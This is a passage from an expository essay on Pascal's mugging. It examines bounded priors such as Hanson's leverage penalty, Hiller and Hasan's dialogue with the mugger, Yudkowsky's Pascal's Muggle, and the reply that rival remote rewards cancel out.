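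It is not obvious how much these results should worry a discounter. If her threshold is one in a trillion instead of one in 1,000, a swindler needs about a trillion trades to take her round the wheel. She could avoid paying the fee by making a plan at the start and keeping to it, though Tarsney doubts that a past decision has the authority to override what a person now rationally prefers. Reckless agents can't fairly hold these results against her, because they fall into a similar trap with the two coins. An agent who maximises a bounded utility function escapes all three traps, but must accept the odd verdicts about distant galaxies and extra seconds of misery.

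In practice the three positions may often agree. Nobody knows how much value there is in the parts of the world a choice does not affect, including how many people and animals have lived and how well. Tarsney adds this background uncertainty to an agent's options, assuming that value is additive and impartial. When the uncertainty is large enough, the option with the higher expected value often has at least as good a chance as its rival of reaching any given level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some levels. An agent who caps utility or discounts tails should then choose it, just as a reckless agent would. This holds for a long shot with an astronomically large payoff if its probability is greater than roughly the value of the sure alternative divided by the spread of the background uncertainty.

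That condition does not depend on the size of the promised payoff. Good public health charities are estimated to save a life for about $3,500, so take five dollars to be worth about one seven-hundredth of a life. If the background spread is a billion lives, the threshold is about one in 700 billion. Background uncertainty gives the listener a reason to pay if he thinks the mugger is more likely than that to deliver, even if he caps utility or discounts tails. If he thinks the probability is lower, this argument does not require him to pay, however much the mugger promises.

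## Priors that shrink as fast as the promised stakes grow

So far the listener has given the promise the same probability however large it grew. Under a bounded prior, the probability falls at least as fast as the stakes rise, so the listener needs neither a ceiling on utility nor a cut-off for probabilities. Bostrom's Pascal showed this caution while the mugger was offering only money, and a bounded prior extends it to promises of every size. The difficulty is finding a reason to adopt such a prior other than wanting to refuse the mugger's request for five dollars.

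### How fast the probability must fall

Let $P(N)$ be the probability that paying secures a reward of size $N$, in the same units as the cost of paying, $c$. Suppose there is a fixed number $b$ such that $P(N)$ is never more than $b/N$. The expected gain from a promise of size $N$ is then

$$N \times P(N) \le N \times \frac{b}{N} = b.$$

If $b$ is smaller than $c$, the listener should refuse every promise from the mugger. For example, if $b$ is one dollar, a promise of $1,000 has at most a one in 1,000 chance of being kept, and a promise of a million dollars has at most a one in a million chance, so neither is worth more than a dollar. Adding another arrow to the mugger's number lowers the bound on the probability by the same factor as it raises the reward.

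A probability that falls more slowly than the promised reward grows does not protect the listener from large enough promises. Suppose the probability of receiving a promised $N$ dollars is one millionth divided by the square root of $N$. The expected gain is then $\sqrt{N}$ divided by a million, which reaches five dollars at a promise of 25 trillion dollars and keeps rising. The universal prior falls much more slowly than the probability in this example.

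The bound limits what one promise is worth, but the expected value of all possible stakes may still be infinite. If the chance of stakes of at least $N$ is exactly $b/N$ for every whole number $N$, the expected stakes are $b(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots)$, which has no finite sum. The series grows slowly, and counting stakes only up to a googol gives about $231b$, but the mugger's numbers are far larger than that. So an expected utility maximiser needs a prior that falls somewhat faster than $1/N$, or a second penalty.

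### Before or after the promise

The outcome of Bostrom's mugging depends on who has to name a number first. His mugger gets Pascal to state a probability, $p$, and can then promise any reward larger than $c/p$, where $c$ is the amount Pascal would hand over. If the mugger has to name the reward, $N$, first, Pascal can reply with a probability below $c/N$ and keep his money.

The philosopher Peter Baumann objected in 2009 that a probability that doesn't depend on the size of the promise is "extremely implausible". *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, tries to strengthen his objection by showing that such a probability is contradictory. There are infinitely many numbers the mugger might name, and if each has the same positive probability, the probabilities add up to infinity.

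This would be right if the probabilities belonged to mutually exclusive events, such as the mugger picking one number rather than another. But the chance that he delivers ten days if he promises ten and the chance that he delivers 1,000 if he promises 1,000 do not have to add up to any fixed total. A listener may consistently give one chance in 10^16 to the hypothesis that the mugger has unlimited powers and always keeps his word. Before she hears his promise, she must then give at least that chance to his keeping it, whatever it turns out to be.

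Hearing the promise may change her mind, though. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue with a Pascal who won't give any odds until he knows the reward. Their mugger admits that Pascal might reasonably lower his probability after hearing the reward, because he will have learned something. By Bayes's theorem, the listener's odds that the mugger is honest and all-powerful are multiplied by the probability that such a being would name that number, divided by the probability that a fraud would. If frauds are much more likely to name huge numbers, the listener's probability can fall as $N$ grows, even if she never gave unlimited powers a probability of zero.

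However, bringing it down to about one in 3↑↑↑↑3 would require that the honest being is almost 3↑↑↑↑3 times less likely than a fraud to name that number, and it is hard to see how anyone could know this. In a footnote, Hiller and Hasan add that a being with such powers would hardly need anyone's wallet, so asking for one is evidence against having them. They are probably right, but the request makes the story less credible only by a fixed factor, say a million, and the mugger can make up for that with a larger promise. Justifying a bounded prior requires a reason that gets stronger as $N$ increases.

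### Hanson's leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson offered such a reason in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2007 post. He suggested that a random person's claims about their powers have little correlation with whether huge numbers of people get hurt. Hardly anyone ever gets to decide the fate of a vast number of others, and a listener who believed the mugger would have to think she was one of the very few who do.

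To see where the $1/N$ comes from, suppose that in a world of a million people, each person's fate has exactly one controller. At most 1,000 people, or one in a thousand, can then control 1,000 fates each, and at most one person can control all million. In general, no more than one person in $N$ can control $N$ fates. *Pascal's Muggle* allows up to ten people to share responsibility for an event, and up to ten events to settle a person's fate. This raises the limit to $100/N$, which still shrinks in inverse proportion to $N$.

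This argument depends the least on the mugger of all the reasons for a bounded prior, because the counting holds for any finite population, whether or not anyone in it ever makes an extravagant promise. To turn the counting into a prior, the listener must also reason as if she were a random member of that population before she looks at her own situation. Many people find this extra assumption natural, but Yudkowsky worried that it might have absurd consequences elsewhere.

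The counting argument also applies to a bystander who overhears the mugger's offer, even though she controls nobody's fate. At most a handful of people can be standing near each person who controls $N$ fates, so witnessing such an offer is almost as rare as receiving one. Given the same evidence, the bystander should therefore be almost as sceptical as the person who receives the offer.

The limit disappears if there are infinitely many people, because all of them can then control $N$ others without running out of people to control. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that a theory of rational choice shouldn't depend on whether cosmologists currently think the universe is infinite. Yudkowsky replies that if the trouble appears only with infinity, perhaps infinity is the problem. This is a fair suspicion about the mathematics, but it doesn't much help someone who thinks the universe may well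 be infinite.

The penalty also fits some muggings better than others. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens other people, but Bostrom's offers extra happy days only to Pascal himself. The penalty could count moments instead of people, since very few moments in a world can have $N$ later moments depending on them. That would make an enormously long life improbable, but it would not make it improbable that a mugger could provide a single moment of pleasure 3↑↑↑3 times as intense as any other, because a more intense moment still counts as one moment.

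*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* raises a more practical worry. What the present generation does about global warming will affect billions or trillions of future people. A leverage penalty would therefore set the prior probability that people now alive can do anything about the problem at around one in hundreds of billions or trillions, which seems far too pessimistic.

Yudkowsky has a good answer, which is that plentiful evidence can overcome a low prior, as it does with the written record of coin tosses. He supposes that the reachable universe could one day support about 10^80 centuries of life, and that their fate depends on the 10^11 or so people who have ever lived on Earth. Allowing for ten decisive occasions, the prior chance of being one of those people is about 10^-68. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and human eyes send the brain around a million bits a second.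 If only people on early Earth have experiences like looking around an ordinary room, one of them is about 10^69 times likelier to have such experiences than a random member of the universe's population. A person can therefore accept the leverage penalty and still be confident that she lives on Earth at an unusually important time.

### Penalties on running time

A bounded prior might instead come from the cost of computing a world. One can take the universal prior's weight for a program of $K$ bits, $2^{-K}$, and divide it by the number of steps, $T$, that the program takes. A program that simulates $N$ people one by one must take at least $N$ steps, so

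$$\text{weight} = \frac{2^{-K}}{T} \le \frac{2^{-K}}{N},$$

and the expected number of lives it contributes is at most $2^{-K}$. This blocks the mugger even if nobody in the simulated world controls anybody else.

Yudkowsky worries that this penalty would favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are only lights on a painted backdrop. Keeping track of 10^80 atoms takes at least 10^80 steps. Suppose a program that computes only what one observer sees takes 10^30 steps. Its 166-bit advantage then gives it more weight unless it is over 166 bits longer. No telescope could correct the mistake, because both programs generate the same images. The leverage penalty avoids this problem because it makes it improbable that someone occupies a special place in a large universe, without making the large universe itself improbable.

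*Pascal's Mugging* adds that the penalty would favour the view that nothing exists except one human mind, because a rough simulation of that mind takes much less computation than real quantum physics. Someone with a slow computer has reason to use theories that are quick to compute, but that is no reason to expect the world to be quick to compute. The mugger's story also includes an outside world with practically unlimited computing power, where long computations may be no rarer than short ones. Without an argument that reality has limited computing power, the running-time penalty looks like something added just to stop the mugger.

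### The linear prior

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* compares priors by how much money a mugger could get out of them, and makes no claim about how the world works. If the probability falls more slowly than the reward rises, the mugger can raise the reward. If it falls faster, according to the essay, he can divide one large offer into many small ones. Suppose the probability of getting $N$ dollars is $1/N^2$. An offer of $100,000 for $20 is then worth a thousandth of a cent, so the listener refuses. But an offer of $50 for a penny is worth two cents, so she accepts, and after 2,000 such offers she has paid $20 for a promised total of $100,000. The essay recommends a probability exactly proportional to $1/N$, on the grounds that dividing the offer then makes no difference.

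Under the linear prior, every promise has the same expected value, $b$, so 2,000 small promises are together worth 2,000 times as much as one large one. If $b$ is five cents, the listener refuses to pay $20 for $100,000 but accepts each of the penny offers. *Pascal's Muggle* contains a comic version of the same mistake. A listener thinks the mugger has exactly a one in 3↑↑↑3 chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 lives, and declines to pay five dollars. The listener then offers a penny for a five-hundredth as many lives, and decides that this also saves one life on average.

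The essay's claim would be true if the probability depended on the price as well as on the reward. But then a mugger who asked for $20 would be 2,000 times as credible as one who asked for a penny and promised the same reward. A simpler remedy is to recognise the 2,000 offers as parts of a single offer and judge the total. This works equally well when the probability falls faster than $1/N$.

The essay also points out that a listener can learn from broken promises. Each one lowers $b$, and once $b$ is below the price she stops paying, so she loses only a limited amount. This is an advantage over a prior that a mugger can always beat with a larger number, but the linear prior isn't the only one that has it.

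The author finally suggests that 3↑↑↑↑3 looks simple only because of the mathematical language we use. Its description is astronomically long in some other languages, and the author guesses that the average length over all languages equals the size of the number. If so, the universal prior would already penalize size severely. But a program of fixed length can translate any other language into a given universal programming language, so choosing a different language adds at most a fixed number of bits to the usual descriptions. Adding a few more arrows produces a number large enough to outweigh any such fixed penalty. The case for the linear prior is therefore mostly that it stops muggers, which other priors also do.

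### Pascal's probability functions and the Boss

Hiller and Hasan show how hard it is for a listener to choose a suitable prior without a reason for it. When their Pascal declines to give odds in advance, the mugger asks for a whole function, with a probability for each number of days of bliss he might promise. Pascal thinks there is about one chance in a billion of getting even one day, and proposes that a promise of $x$ days comes true with probability

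$$\frac{1}{10^6\,(x + 1{,}000)}.$$

This is a bounded prior. Multiplying it by $x$ always gives less than one millionth of a day, while the wallet is worth a day to him.

The mugger then asks for the value of agreeing before Pascal knows what the promise will be. For this, Pascal also needs the chance that the mugger will promise each number of days. He guesses $1/2^n$ for $n$ days, so that small promises are the most likely, and adds up the results:

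$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{n}{2^n \times 10^6\,(n+1{,}000)}$$

Nearly all of this sum comes from the first few terms, in which $10^6(n+1{,}000)$ is close to a billion. The sum of $n/2^n$ is 2, so the total is about two billionths of a day. Hiller and Hasan give about one billionth, but either way Pascal should keep his wallet. A different guess about the promises wouldn't change that, because an average of numbers all below a millionth is also below a millionth.

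The mugger then introduces his Boss, who has arranged for reinforcements. If the mugger was going to offer $n$ days, there will be $2^n$ others just like him, each silently promising Pascal the same $n$ days. The mugger argues that none of them is less likely than he is to keep the promise, so Pascal must multiply each term by $2^n$. This cancels the $2^n$ in the denominator, leaving $n/(10^6(n+1{,}000))$. These terms approach one millionth as $n$ grows, so their sum is infinite. Pascal thinks there is only one chance in 1,000 quadrillion that the mugger is serious about these colleagues. The mugger invites him to divide by that number, but the sum is still infinite after dividing by $10^{18}$.

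Pascal compares this to the St Petersburg game, whose expected value is also infinite. The mugger answers that his offer is harder to avoid, because the game requires a coin and a bank that seems able to pay, while anyone can imagine at any time that the next stranger works for the Boss and will reward them for handing over their wallet without explanation.

Pascal therefore replaces his function with one that falls exponentially. The three calculations are as follows, before any reduction for doubts about whether the others exist:

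| Chance that each promiser delivers $n$ days | Number of promisers | Expected days of bliss |
|---|---|---|
| $1/(10^6(n+1{,}000))$ | 1 | about 2 × 10^-9 |
| $1/(10^6(n+1{,}000))$ | $2^n$ | infinite |
| $1/(10^6(2^n+1{,}000))$ | $2^n$ | about 5.3 × 10^-8 |

Pascal divides the last figure by 10 quadrillion to allow for those doubts and gets about 5 × 10^-24. Hiller and Hasan's figure is about 10^-25, but the difference doesn't affect the decision.

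The new function has a worse problem than the one the mugger notices. It makes the sum finite only because Pascal thinks large promises unlikely. If the mugger names a large $n$, the $2^n$ promisers cancel the $2^n$ in the new function, and the offer is worth about $n/10^6$ days, or $n/10^{22}$ after the division. A promise of $10^{24}$ days is worth about 100 days, so Pascal should hand over his wallet. To be safe, he would have to make the probability fall with the total stakes, $n \times 2^n$, rather than with $2^n$ alone.

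The mugger's own complaint is that Pascal has no reason for the change except that he wants to keep his wallet. Pascal accepts this and sums up his position in a quadrilemma:

1. He can give a lowest probability that applies to every promise, and the mugger will promise enough to outweigh it.
2. He can let the probability fall at the same rate as the reward rises, and he ends up with something like the St Petersburg game.
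3. He can let it fall faster, and change it again whenever the mugger or the Boss thinks of something new, which is ad hoc.
4. He can refuse to give any probabilities, but then he needs to explain why he gives them for anything else.

The second option is stronger than Pascal allows. His first function gave a finite answer until the Boss multiplied the number of muggers, and it failed then because he had applied it to each mugger separately. If he had said from the start that his probability falls in proportion to the total at stake, the Boss's announcement would have lowered it by the same factor as it raised the stakes, without Pascal changing his mind to suit himself.

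Pascal would still need a reason for saying so. Hanson's counting argument would give him one if the muggers were promising to save other people, because it depends on how many fates the listener controls, not on how many muggers there are. But they are promising days of bliss to Pascal himself, and the counting argument is weakest when the reward goes to the listener. Hiller and Hasan's own solution matches the mugger's offer with equally good remote possibilities if Pascal refuses, without changing the probability function.

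### Evidence that no one could receive

*Pascal's Muggle*, by Yudkowsky, objects to a leverage penalty, and the objection would apply to any prior that falls this fast. Its muggle, named after the people without magic in the Harry Potter novels, cannot recognise magic even when it happens in front of him. He refuses to give five dollars to a mugger who promises to save a googolplex lives in return, because he puts the chance of being able to help so many people at about one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky above the alley, and people in the next street scream, so they evidently see it too. The muggle will now believe that the man is a Matrix Lord, but he still thinks there is practically no chance that five dollars will save a googolplex lives.

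Bayes's theorem shows why. The odds on a hypothesis after some evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose the listener is sure to see the sky open if the mugger is telling the truth, and has a one-in-a-billion chance of seeing or hallucinating it if he isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 10^9.

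If she had given the mugger odds of one to a million, the odds are now 1,000 to one in his favour. If they started at one to 10^68, they are now one to 10^59, and more evidence of the same quality could eventually persuade her. But if they started at one to a googolplex, which has a googol zeros, the evidence removes only nine of those zeros.

She can't make up the difference by collecting more evidence, because the chance that her senses or brain have gone wrong limits every likelihood ratio. Yudkowsky imagines someone who receives a million bits a second for a century, with at least one chance in a trillion of error in each bit. The combined ratio is at most about 10 to the power of 4 × 10^16. He allows a much larger ratio, 10 to the power of 10^26, but a googolplex has 10^100 zeros and even that ratio would remove only 10^26 of them.

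The same prior causes trouble in physics. A colleague at the muggle's institute shows him simple equations that exactly fit all the telescope data on dark energy. He works out that if they are true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create about a googolplex people, and the people now on Earth would be able to decide whether those people ever exist. He gives one chance in a googolplex to anyone having that much influence, so he tells his colleague that the equations must be wrong.

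A prior that shrinks with the stakes can also lead a physicist to reject a well-tested theory because of how many descendants it would permit. This seems a more serious problem than refusing to pay a mugger who has opened the sky to prove his powers, because the physicist is clearly wrong, while it is unclear how anyone should behave towards a Matrix Lord.

A defender of the leverage penalty can answer this example. The penalty applies to the joint claim that the equations are true and that people on Earth control the fate of a googolplex others, so the muggle could accept the equations and doubt that he is where he seems to be. If a googolplex people exist, even a very rare hallucination happens to a great many of them. If each person has one chance in 10 to the power of 10^26 of hallucinating that they are in his position, the number of people who do so is a googolplex with only 10^26 of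 its zeros removed. Almost everyone with evidence of controlling a googolplex lives would then be mistaken. The muggle would be right to doubt his own importance, but he would also have to doubt that he is in his office at the institute.

### Yudkowsky's repairs

A listener who applies the penalty strictly can still treat the open sky as evidence. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of $L$ raises a tiny probability from $b/N$ to about $Lb/N$, and multiplying that by $N$ lives gives an expected value of about $Lb$. If $b$ is one life and the evidence is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest than if he is lying, paying saves about a billion lives on average. The listener therefore hands over the five dollars, although she still thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. She would do the same if he promised 3↑↑↑4 lives, because $N$ cancels, so the mugger can raise the expected value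 of paying only by providing better evidence.

Yudkowsky found this better than the muggle's behaviour, since the listener at least reacts to what she sees, but he thought it a bit too clever. He was nervous that someone could act on a probability of around a billion in 3↑↑↑3. The prior also assigns too much probability to the mugger's claim. If $b$ is one life, paying five dollars saves a life on average before the mugger has shown any evidence, and no good charity saves lives nearly as cheaply.

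He therefore combined the leverage penalty with the usual penalty on complexity. A hypothesis that takes $K$ bits to specify and makes $N$ lives depend on the listener gets a probability of about $2^{-K}/N$, so it adds only about $2^{-K}$ lives to the expected total. As long as no program is the beginning of another, the weights $2^{-K}$ of all programs add up to at most 1, so the expected total is finite. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply, because it requires probabilities to stay above some computable bound, and $1/N$ can fall below every such bound.

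If the mugger's story takes 100 bits to specify, his offer is worth about 8 × 10^-31 lives before he provides evidence. If five dollars is worth one seven-hundredth of a life, the listener should pay only if the evidence is about 10^27 times likelier when the mugger is honest than when he is not. A sight that is only a billion times likelier falls far short. It is hard to imagine one that would be enough, because the listener could also see it by going mad, and the chance of that is surely greater than one in 10^27. The combined penalty makes the sums converge, but it also turns the listener back into something like a muggle, whom almost no evidence could persuade.

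Yudkowsky asked whether any state of affairs would make both penalties correct, since probabilities are supposed to describe the world, not just keep a calculation under control. The best he could find was a multiverse containing every possible world, in which simpler worlds are more real and each world divides its share of reality among all the events in it. He called this share "magical reality fluid" to remind himself that he didn't understand what he was talking about. This is at least an attempt to justify the prior independently, though few people would believe in such a multiverse for any other reason.

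Yudkowsky's other repair is for cases where something with a minute prior seems to have happened. Suppose someone gives a hypothesis a probability of 10^-100, then sees evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of 10^10. By Bayes's theorem, her new probability should be about 10^-90. Yudkowsky thinks she should instead suspect that the evidence is weaker than it looks or that her prior was wrong, because people with good priors hardly ever meet such evidence. If the sky opened, he would pay the five dollars, admit that he had misjudged the whole subject, and listen carefully.

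The mugger replies that if Yudkowsky would take the claim seriously after seeing the sky open, he should work backwards to his prior. No evidence could have a likelihood ratio above 10^(10^26), so he must already give the claim a probability of at least about 1 in 10^(10^26). Multiplied by 3↑↑↑3 lives, that probability gives him more than enough reason to pay now.

Yudkowsky admits that he is being inconsistent, but says that a reasoner with limited computing power can't avoid it. Someone might give a mathematical statement a probability of 50 per cent, then raise that to 91 per cent after seeing a lemma that makes the statement almost obvious, even though the axioms implied it all along. In the same way, Yudkowsky might conclude that his prior was a mistake if he saw the sky open, but the mugger has to actually open it and can't just ask him to imagine it.

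This is a sensible description of how people respond to a shock, but it is incomplete as a rule for decisions, and Yudkowsky concedes that he has not fully specified it. If the listener abandons the penalty when the sky opens and gives the mugger any ordinary small probability, such as one in 10^30, then the 3↑↑↑3 lives again outweigh everything else, and she should give him whatever he asks for, even if it is far more than five dollars.

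A listener may also doubt the penalty before anything happens. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that it is a mistake and the ordinary universal prior is correct. If the mugger's story takes 100 bits, she seems to have to give it a probability of at least 10^-9 × 2^-100, or about 10^-39, and this minimum does not shrink as he adds arrows. Yudkowsky's mugger makes a version of this argument when he asks whether anyone could make 3↑↑↑3 statements and be wrong only about once. Obviously no one could, but Yudkowsky denies that this lets the mugger raise the probability of any claim he likes, because if every claim received such an increase, the probabilities would add up to more than 1.

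He is right about claims in general, but the doubt about the penalty is more specific. The universal prior is a complete set of probabilities that already add up to no more than 1, and giving it a billionth of the weight breaks no rule. An agent built with the combined penalty as its only prior would have no such doubt, but a person who adopted the penalty because of an argument about counting can hardly rule out that the argument is wrong. Yudkowsky presented the combined penalty as the best idea he had, and he first called the problem "semi-open" and later "wide-open".

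## The reply that opposite muggers cancel out

Expected utility theory requires the person being mugged to count the remote rewards she might get if she refuses, as well as the one the mugger promises for paying. If those rewards are as large and as likely as the promised one, they cancel it, and the only remaining difference is the five dollars she would lose by paying. She can then refuse without capping her utility, ignoring tiny probabilities or finding a prior that shrinks as the stakes grow.

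### Rival gods

This reply comes from an old objection to Pascal's wager. The eighteenth-century philosopher Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could use Pascal's reasoning just as well. Duncan's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager* tests the objection with a case in which one possible god saves only Christians, another saves only Muslims, and salvation has infinite utility. Both religions then have infinite expected utility, so the wager no longer favours Christianity over Islam. But it still counts against unbelief, because neither god rewards it. If a third possible god saved everyone, unbelief would also have infinite expected utility, but an unbeliever would have only one way of being saved, while each believer would have two.

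What she needs is a god who saves only unbelievers. Duncan reports that the first writer to use one against Pascal was probably Leslie Stephen, in 1898. Yudkowsky's "Professor God", who admits only atheists to heaven, is another. The unbeliever doesn't have to believe in this god, which would disqualify her. She only has to grant that he might exist. The utilities are then symmetrical:

| | God who saves Christians | God who saves Muslims | Professor God | No god |
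|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christianity | ∞ | finite | finite | finite |
| Islam | finite | ∞ | finite | finite |
| Unbelief | finite | finite | ∞ | finite |

Any positive probability multiplied by ∞ is ∞, so all three options have the same expected utility, even if Professor God is a trillion times less likely than his rivals. Yudkowsky says in *Pascal's Mugging* that this makes the original wager easy to deal with, because infinities are "featureless and blank". They are all the same size, so nobody has to compare the probabilities.

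Duncan thinks this is too easy, and he seems to be right. He imagines an urn with a million balls, one of them white. One lottery ticket wins unless the white ball is drawn, and another wins only if it is. If the prize is infinite, both tickets have infinite expected utility, yet nobody would hesitate to choose the first. Jackson and Rogers hold in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager* that the many-gods objection is a formal problem for the wager but not a substantive one. Hájek and Jackson report that Jackson and Rogers compare a 0.9 chance of an infinite reward with a 0.1 chance of one, and think it obvious that one should prefer the 0.9 chance.

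If probabilities matter even when the prize is infinite, a very unlikely god cannot neutralise a more likely one. Duncan shows how close the match has to be by replacing ∞ with an arbitrarily large finite number, $H$. Let $p_C$ be the probability of the god who saves Christians and $p_S$ the probability of the god who saves unbelievers. Christianity is then a better bet than unbelief exactly when

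$$p_C - p_S > \frac{f}{H},$$

where $f$ is the worldly advantage of unbelief. As $H$ grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the slightest difference in probability settles the choice. The mugger's reward is finite from the start, so his listener faces this problem without any detour through infinity.

The rival reward must also be large enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a rival god has to offer infinite utility, or the gods who do will outweigh him. A small chance that a passer-by will give the listener a googol happy days for refusing does almost nothing to offset an equally small chance of 3↑↑↑↑3 happy days for paying. Each time the mugger adds an arrow, the possible reward for refusing must grow to match.

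### A stranger in the alley

Hiller and Hasan apply the objection to the mugging. They name Cargile's *Pascal's Wager* (1966) and Ian Hacking's *The Logic of Pascal's Wager* (1972) as forerunners. In their version, Pascal has tried four ways of assigning or withholding probabilities without success, and is reaching for his wallet when a stranger steps out of the shadows.

The stranger asks everyone to imagine that Pascal declines the mugger's offer of 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss, having given him one chance in 10 quadrillion of delivering. Another figure in the alley then gives Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he declined. The mugger calls this outlandish, but it is metaphysically possible, and he has relied on the principle that nobody should give a probability of zero to anything metaphysically possible. When the stranger asks him for a probability distribution over all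 the rewards Pascal might receive for keeping his wallet, the mugger protests that there are too many to think of and the question isn't fair. Pascal had said much the same when the mugger asked him for odds on any promise at all.

Hiller and Hasan explain the trick with the idea of decision-theoretic salience. A possibility is salient once a person has included it in her calculation, either separately or as one of a long series to which she has given a single probability function. The mugger's speech leads Pascal to include a remote reward for paying but not the remote rewards for refusing. Pascal may set the reward for paying aside once he notices a possibility in favour of refusing that has the same weight. If the mugger has introduced a whole series of rewards, Pascal needs a second series whose members he can match one to one with the first.

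Pascal first tries to justify the match by supposing that any scenario that overturns the laws of nature has about the same minimum probability. The mugger objects that some of these scenarios are combinations of others, and a combination should be less likely than its parts. Pascal answers that the parts are not independent, because if the laws of nature bend in one way, they may well bend in another. That is true, but it does not make the combination as likely as either part alone. The stranger agrees with the mugger on this point and offers a different argument.

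For any choice, he says, each unlikely outcome of one option has a counterpart under another option, with the same probability and the same reward. If Pascal gives up his wallet, it might grow wings in the mugger's house and land in the mugger's sink. That is more likely if the mugger takes it home than if Pascal keeps it. If Pascal keeps it, it might grow wings in his own house and land in his own sink, and as far as anyone can tell this is just as likely. So Pascal's choice affects the probability of each outcome, and some remote outcomes can be more likely than others, but the possibility that the wallet flies doesn't make either option better.

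Suppose that paying brings a 1 in 10^16 chance of 10^18 happy days and a 1 in 10^30 chance of 10^40 happy days, and that refusing brings the same chances of the same rewards. Refusing is then better because Pascal also keeps his wallet, and he can see this without adding up the expected values. This helps with the mugger's Boss, whose promises had an infinite expected value. If refusing also has an infinite expected value, subtracting one from the other gives no definite answer, but Pascal can still compare the two series of chances and rewards term by term.

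### Why smallness is not the reason

The mugger accuses Pascal of ignoring his offer because its probability is tiny. Hiller and Hasan think that ignoring tiny probabilities is irrational, and they use two cases to show that their own reply does not involve ignoring them.

In one case, Pascal drives to work. His car's exhaust has a slight chance of making the world worse and an even slighter chance of making it better. The two don't fully cancel out, so he has to count the risk of harm, however small it is. He drives anyway because he hopes that getting to work and the other benefits outweigh the expected harm.

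In the other case, the mugger might knock Pascal out ten seconds and one quadrillionth of a second from now, or ten seconds and two quadrillionths, and so on. Each of these events is extremely unlikely, perhaps even less likely than the magical reward, so a person who ignored everything below some threshold of probability might ignore them all and stay where he was. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal takes several steps back because moving away lowers his overall chance of being knocked out. The mugger objects that each separate event would still be negligible. The stranger agrees, but gives Pascal the better answer that each event is less likely if he moves away than if he stays close. The risks of staying and moving therefore don't cancel out, however finely Pascal divides the time.

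Because of this restraint, the reply works only against long shots that have counterparts. Hiller and Hasan say that it answers Balfour's mugger, who appeals to the risk of human extinction rather than to magic, only where the risks he describes are symmetrical. They believe that some of them are, but leave the reasons for another time. A donor deciding whether to fund work against an unlikely catastrophe therefore has to find out whether doing nothing is just as likely to prevent it, and usually it won't be.

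### How exact the match must be

Let $N$ be the size of a remote reward and $c$ the cost of paying. If the reward has probability $p$ when the listener pays and $q$ when she refuses, then

$$EU(\text{pay}) - EU(\text{refuse}) = N(p - q) - c.$$

Suppose the reward is 10^40 times as valuable as the payment and has a probability of 10^-20 if she pays. Suppose that on refusing it is less probable by just one part in a million. Hardly anyone would claim to estimate such probabilities to within a factor of ten, let alone a millionth. Yet paying still gains

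$$10^{40} \times 10^{-20} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{14}$$

times what it costs. The listener should refuse only if the two probabilities agree to within one part in 10^20.

The accuracy she needs depends on the expected reward, as three examples show, with rewards measured in multiples of the payment:

| Promised reward | Probability if she pays | Expected reward | Refusing is better if the reward is less probable by under |
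|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 10^-16 | 100 | one part in 100 |
| 10^40 | 10^-20 | 10^20 | one part in 10^20 |
| 10^100 | 10^-20 | 10^80 | one part in 10^80 |

The top row has the numbers from Bostrom's dialogue. Cancellation doesn't have to be very exact there, since Pascal can keep his wallet if he thinks refusing is more than 99 per cent as likely as paying to bring him the same reward. But if his probability stays fixed, the mugger can promise more, and the larger the promise, the more closely the two likelihoods must match. At 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, no estimate based on evidence could be close enough.

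A slight imbalance in the other direction would be nearly as awkward. If refusing made the reward of 10^40 more probable by one part in a million, the listener would keep her five dollars, but she would have to refuse even if doing so cost her everything she owned. She would give the mugger the right answer, but because another remote possibility determined her choice as completely as his offer would have.

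Hiller and Hasan rely on exact equality. Their stranger says that the total expected value of the unlikely outcomes is equal on the two sides, and adds that if it isn't, "then maybe he should take your offer". It is hard to explain why the two totals would be exactly equal.

The universal prior does not guarantee that opposite hypotheses about the mugger get equal weight. A program for a world in which the mugger kills if the listener refuses needs only a small change to become a program for a world in which he kills if she pays, so the two hypotheses are about equally complex. But if the shortest program for one of them is a single bit longer, that program has half the weight of the other, and a difference of one half is far larger than anything in the table. A reasoner that calculated the weights strictly would act on any difference it found.

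### Equality from ignorance

An exact equality could also come from a rule about what to believe when there is no evidence either way. In the comments on *Pascal's Mugging*, one reader points out that typing QWERTYUIOP could conceivably cause vast suffering outside our simulated world. He types it anyway, because nothing he knows connects the letters with that result any more than with its opposite.

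Philosophers call the rule behind this the principle of indifference. If at most one of several propositions can be true, and a person has no more evidence for any one of them than for any other, the principle requires her to give them all the same probability, assuming that one of them is true. If she knows only that someone is about to toss a coin, she should give heads a probability of one half, because any other figure would be arbitrary. Hiller and Hasan's stranger relies on something like this when he admits that some remote rewards may be more likely than others "in some objective sense", but denies that Pascal has any reason to favour one set over the other.

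In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves defends this kind of reasoning for ordinary acts. Suppose she stops on her way home to help an old woman across the road. This slightly changes the timing of the rest of both their journeys, which delays or hurries other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A few seconds are enough to change which child they conceive, and so everything that child and its descendants ever do. The value of these later effects far exceeds that of the help.

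Greaves argues that we should not expect the actual effects to cancel. If an act has $n$ independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the average distance of the total from zero grows in proportion to the square root of $n$. For a million effects, it is about 800 units. Nobody can therefore be much more than 50 per cent confident that helping the woman will turn out better than walking past.

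Expected effects can still cancel. Helping the woman might lead to an extra murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but every such story has an exact counterpart in which walking past leads to the dictator. Greaves has no more reason to believe one than the other. If she gives them equal probabilities, they add nothing to the difference in expected value between the two acts, which then depends only on the help itself. She doesn't need to measure the distant future to establish that the probabilities are equal, because they describe her own beliefs.

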